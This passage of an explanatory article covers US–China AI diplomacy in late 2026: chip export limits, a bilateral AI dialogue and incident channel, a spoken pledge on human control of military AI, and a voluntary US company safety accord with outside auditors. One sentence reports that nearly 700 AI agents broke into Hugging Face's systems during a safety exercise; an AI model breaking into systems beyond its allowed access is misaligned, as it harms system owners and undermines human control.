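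The United States already follows part of this strategy by restricting China's access to chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their advantage. He also says that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If China catches up, foreign suppliers' records will no longer show how many chips it has, and inspectors will lose their best source for a baseline.

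### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Washington and Beijing are discussing much more modest measures than inspection. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name does not refer to superintelligence as researchers use the term.

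Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first talks in September and were due to hold the next round on 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging methods would be useful, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

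Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a break-in occurred in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Even with the channel in place, each government would decide for itself what to report, and nobody would check whether it had left something out.

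In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent described the agreement on television but that no written statement included it. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector would struggle to monitor it because software that recommends a target to an officer can look almost the same as software that fires without human approval.

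Trump also said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules for AI, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But he had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could support a deal with China and still oppose a global one, but his position seems to rule out anything like the Scher draft for now.

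The main new arrangement in the United States is the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

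Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

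These auditors would work for the companies they were checking, and the accord gives foreign governments no access. It may still help with the first step Triolo described, because a company that monitors its models properly will have more to report. China has not made similar commitments part of the talks, and its more immediate complaint is about American chip restrictions. According to The Straits Times, its commerce ministry says the November restrictions break an understanding between Trump and Xi, and has threatened unspecified countermeasures. China is holding back for now, and the two presidents are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.
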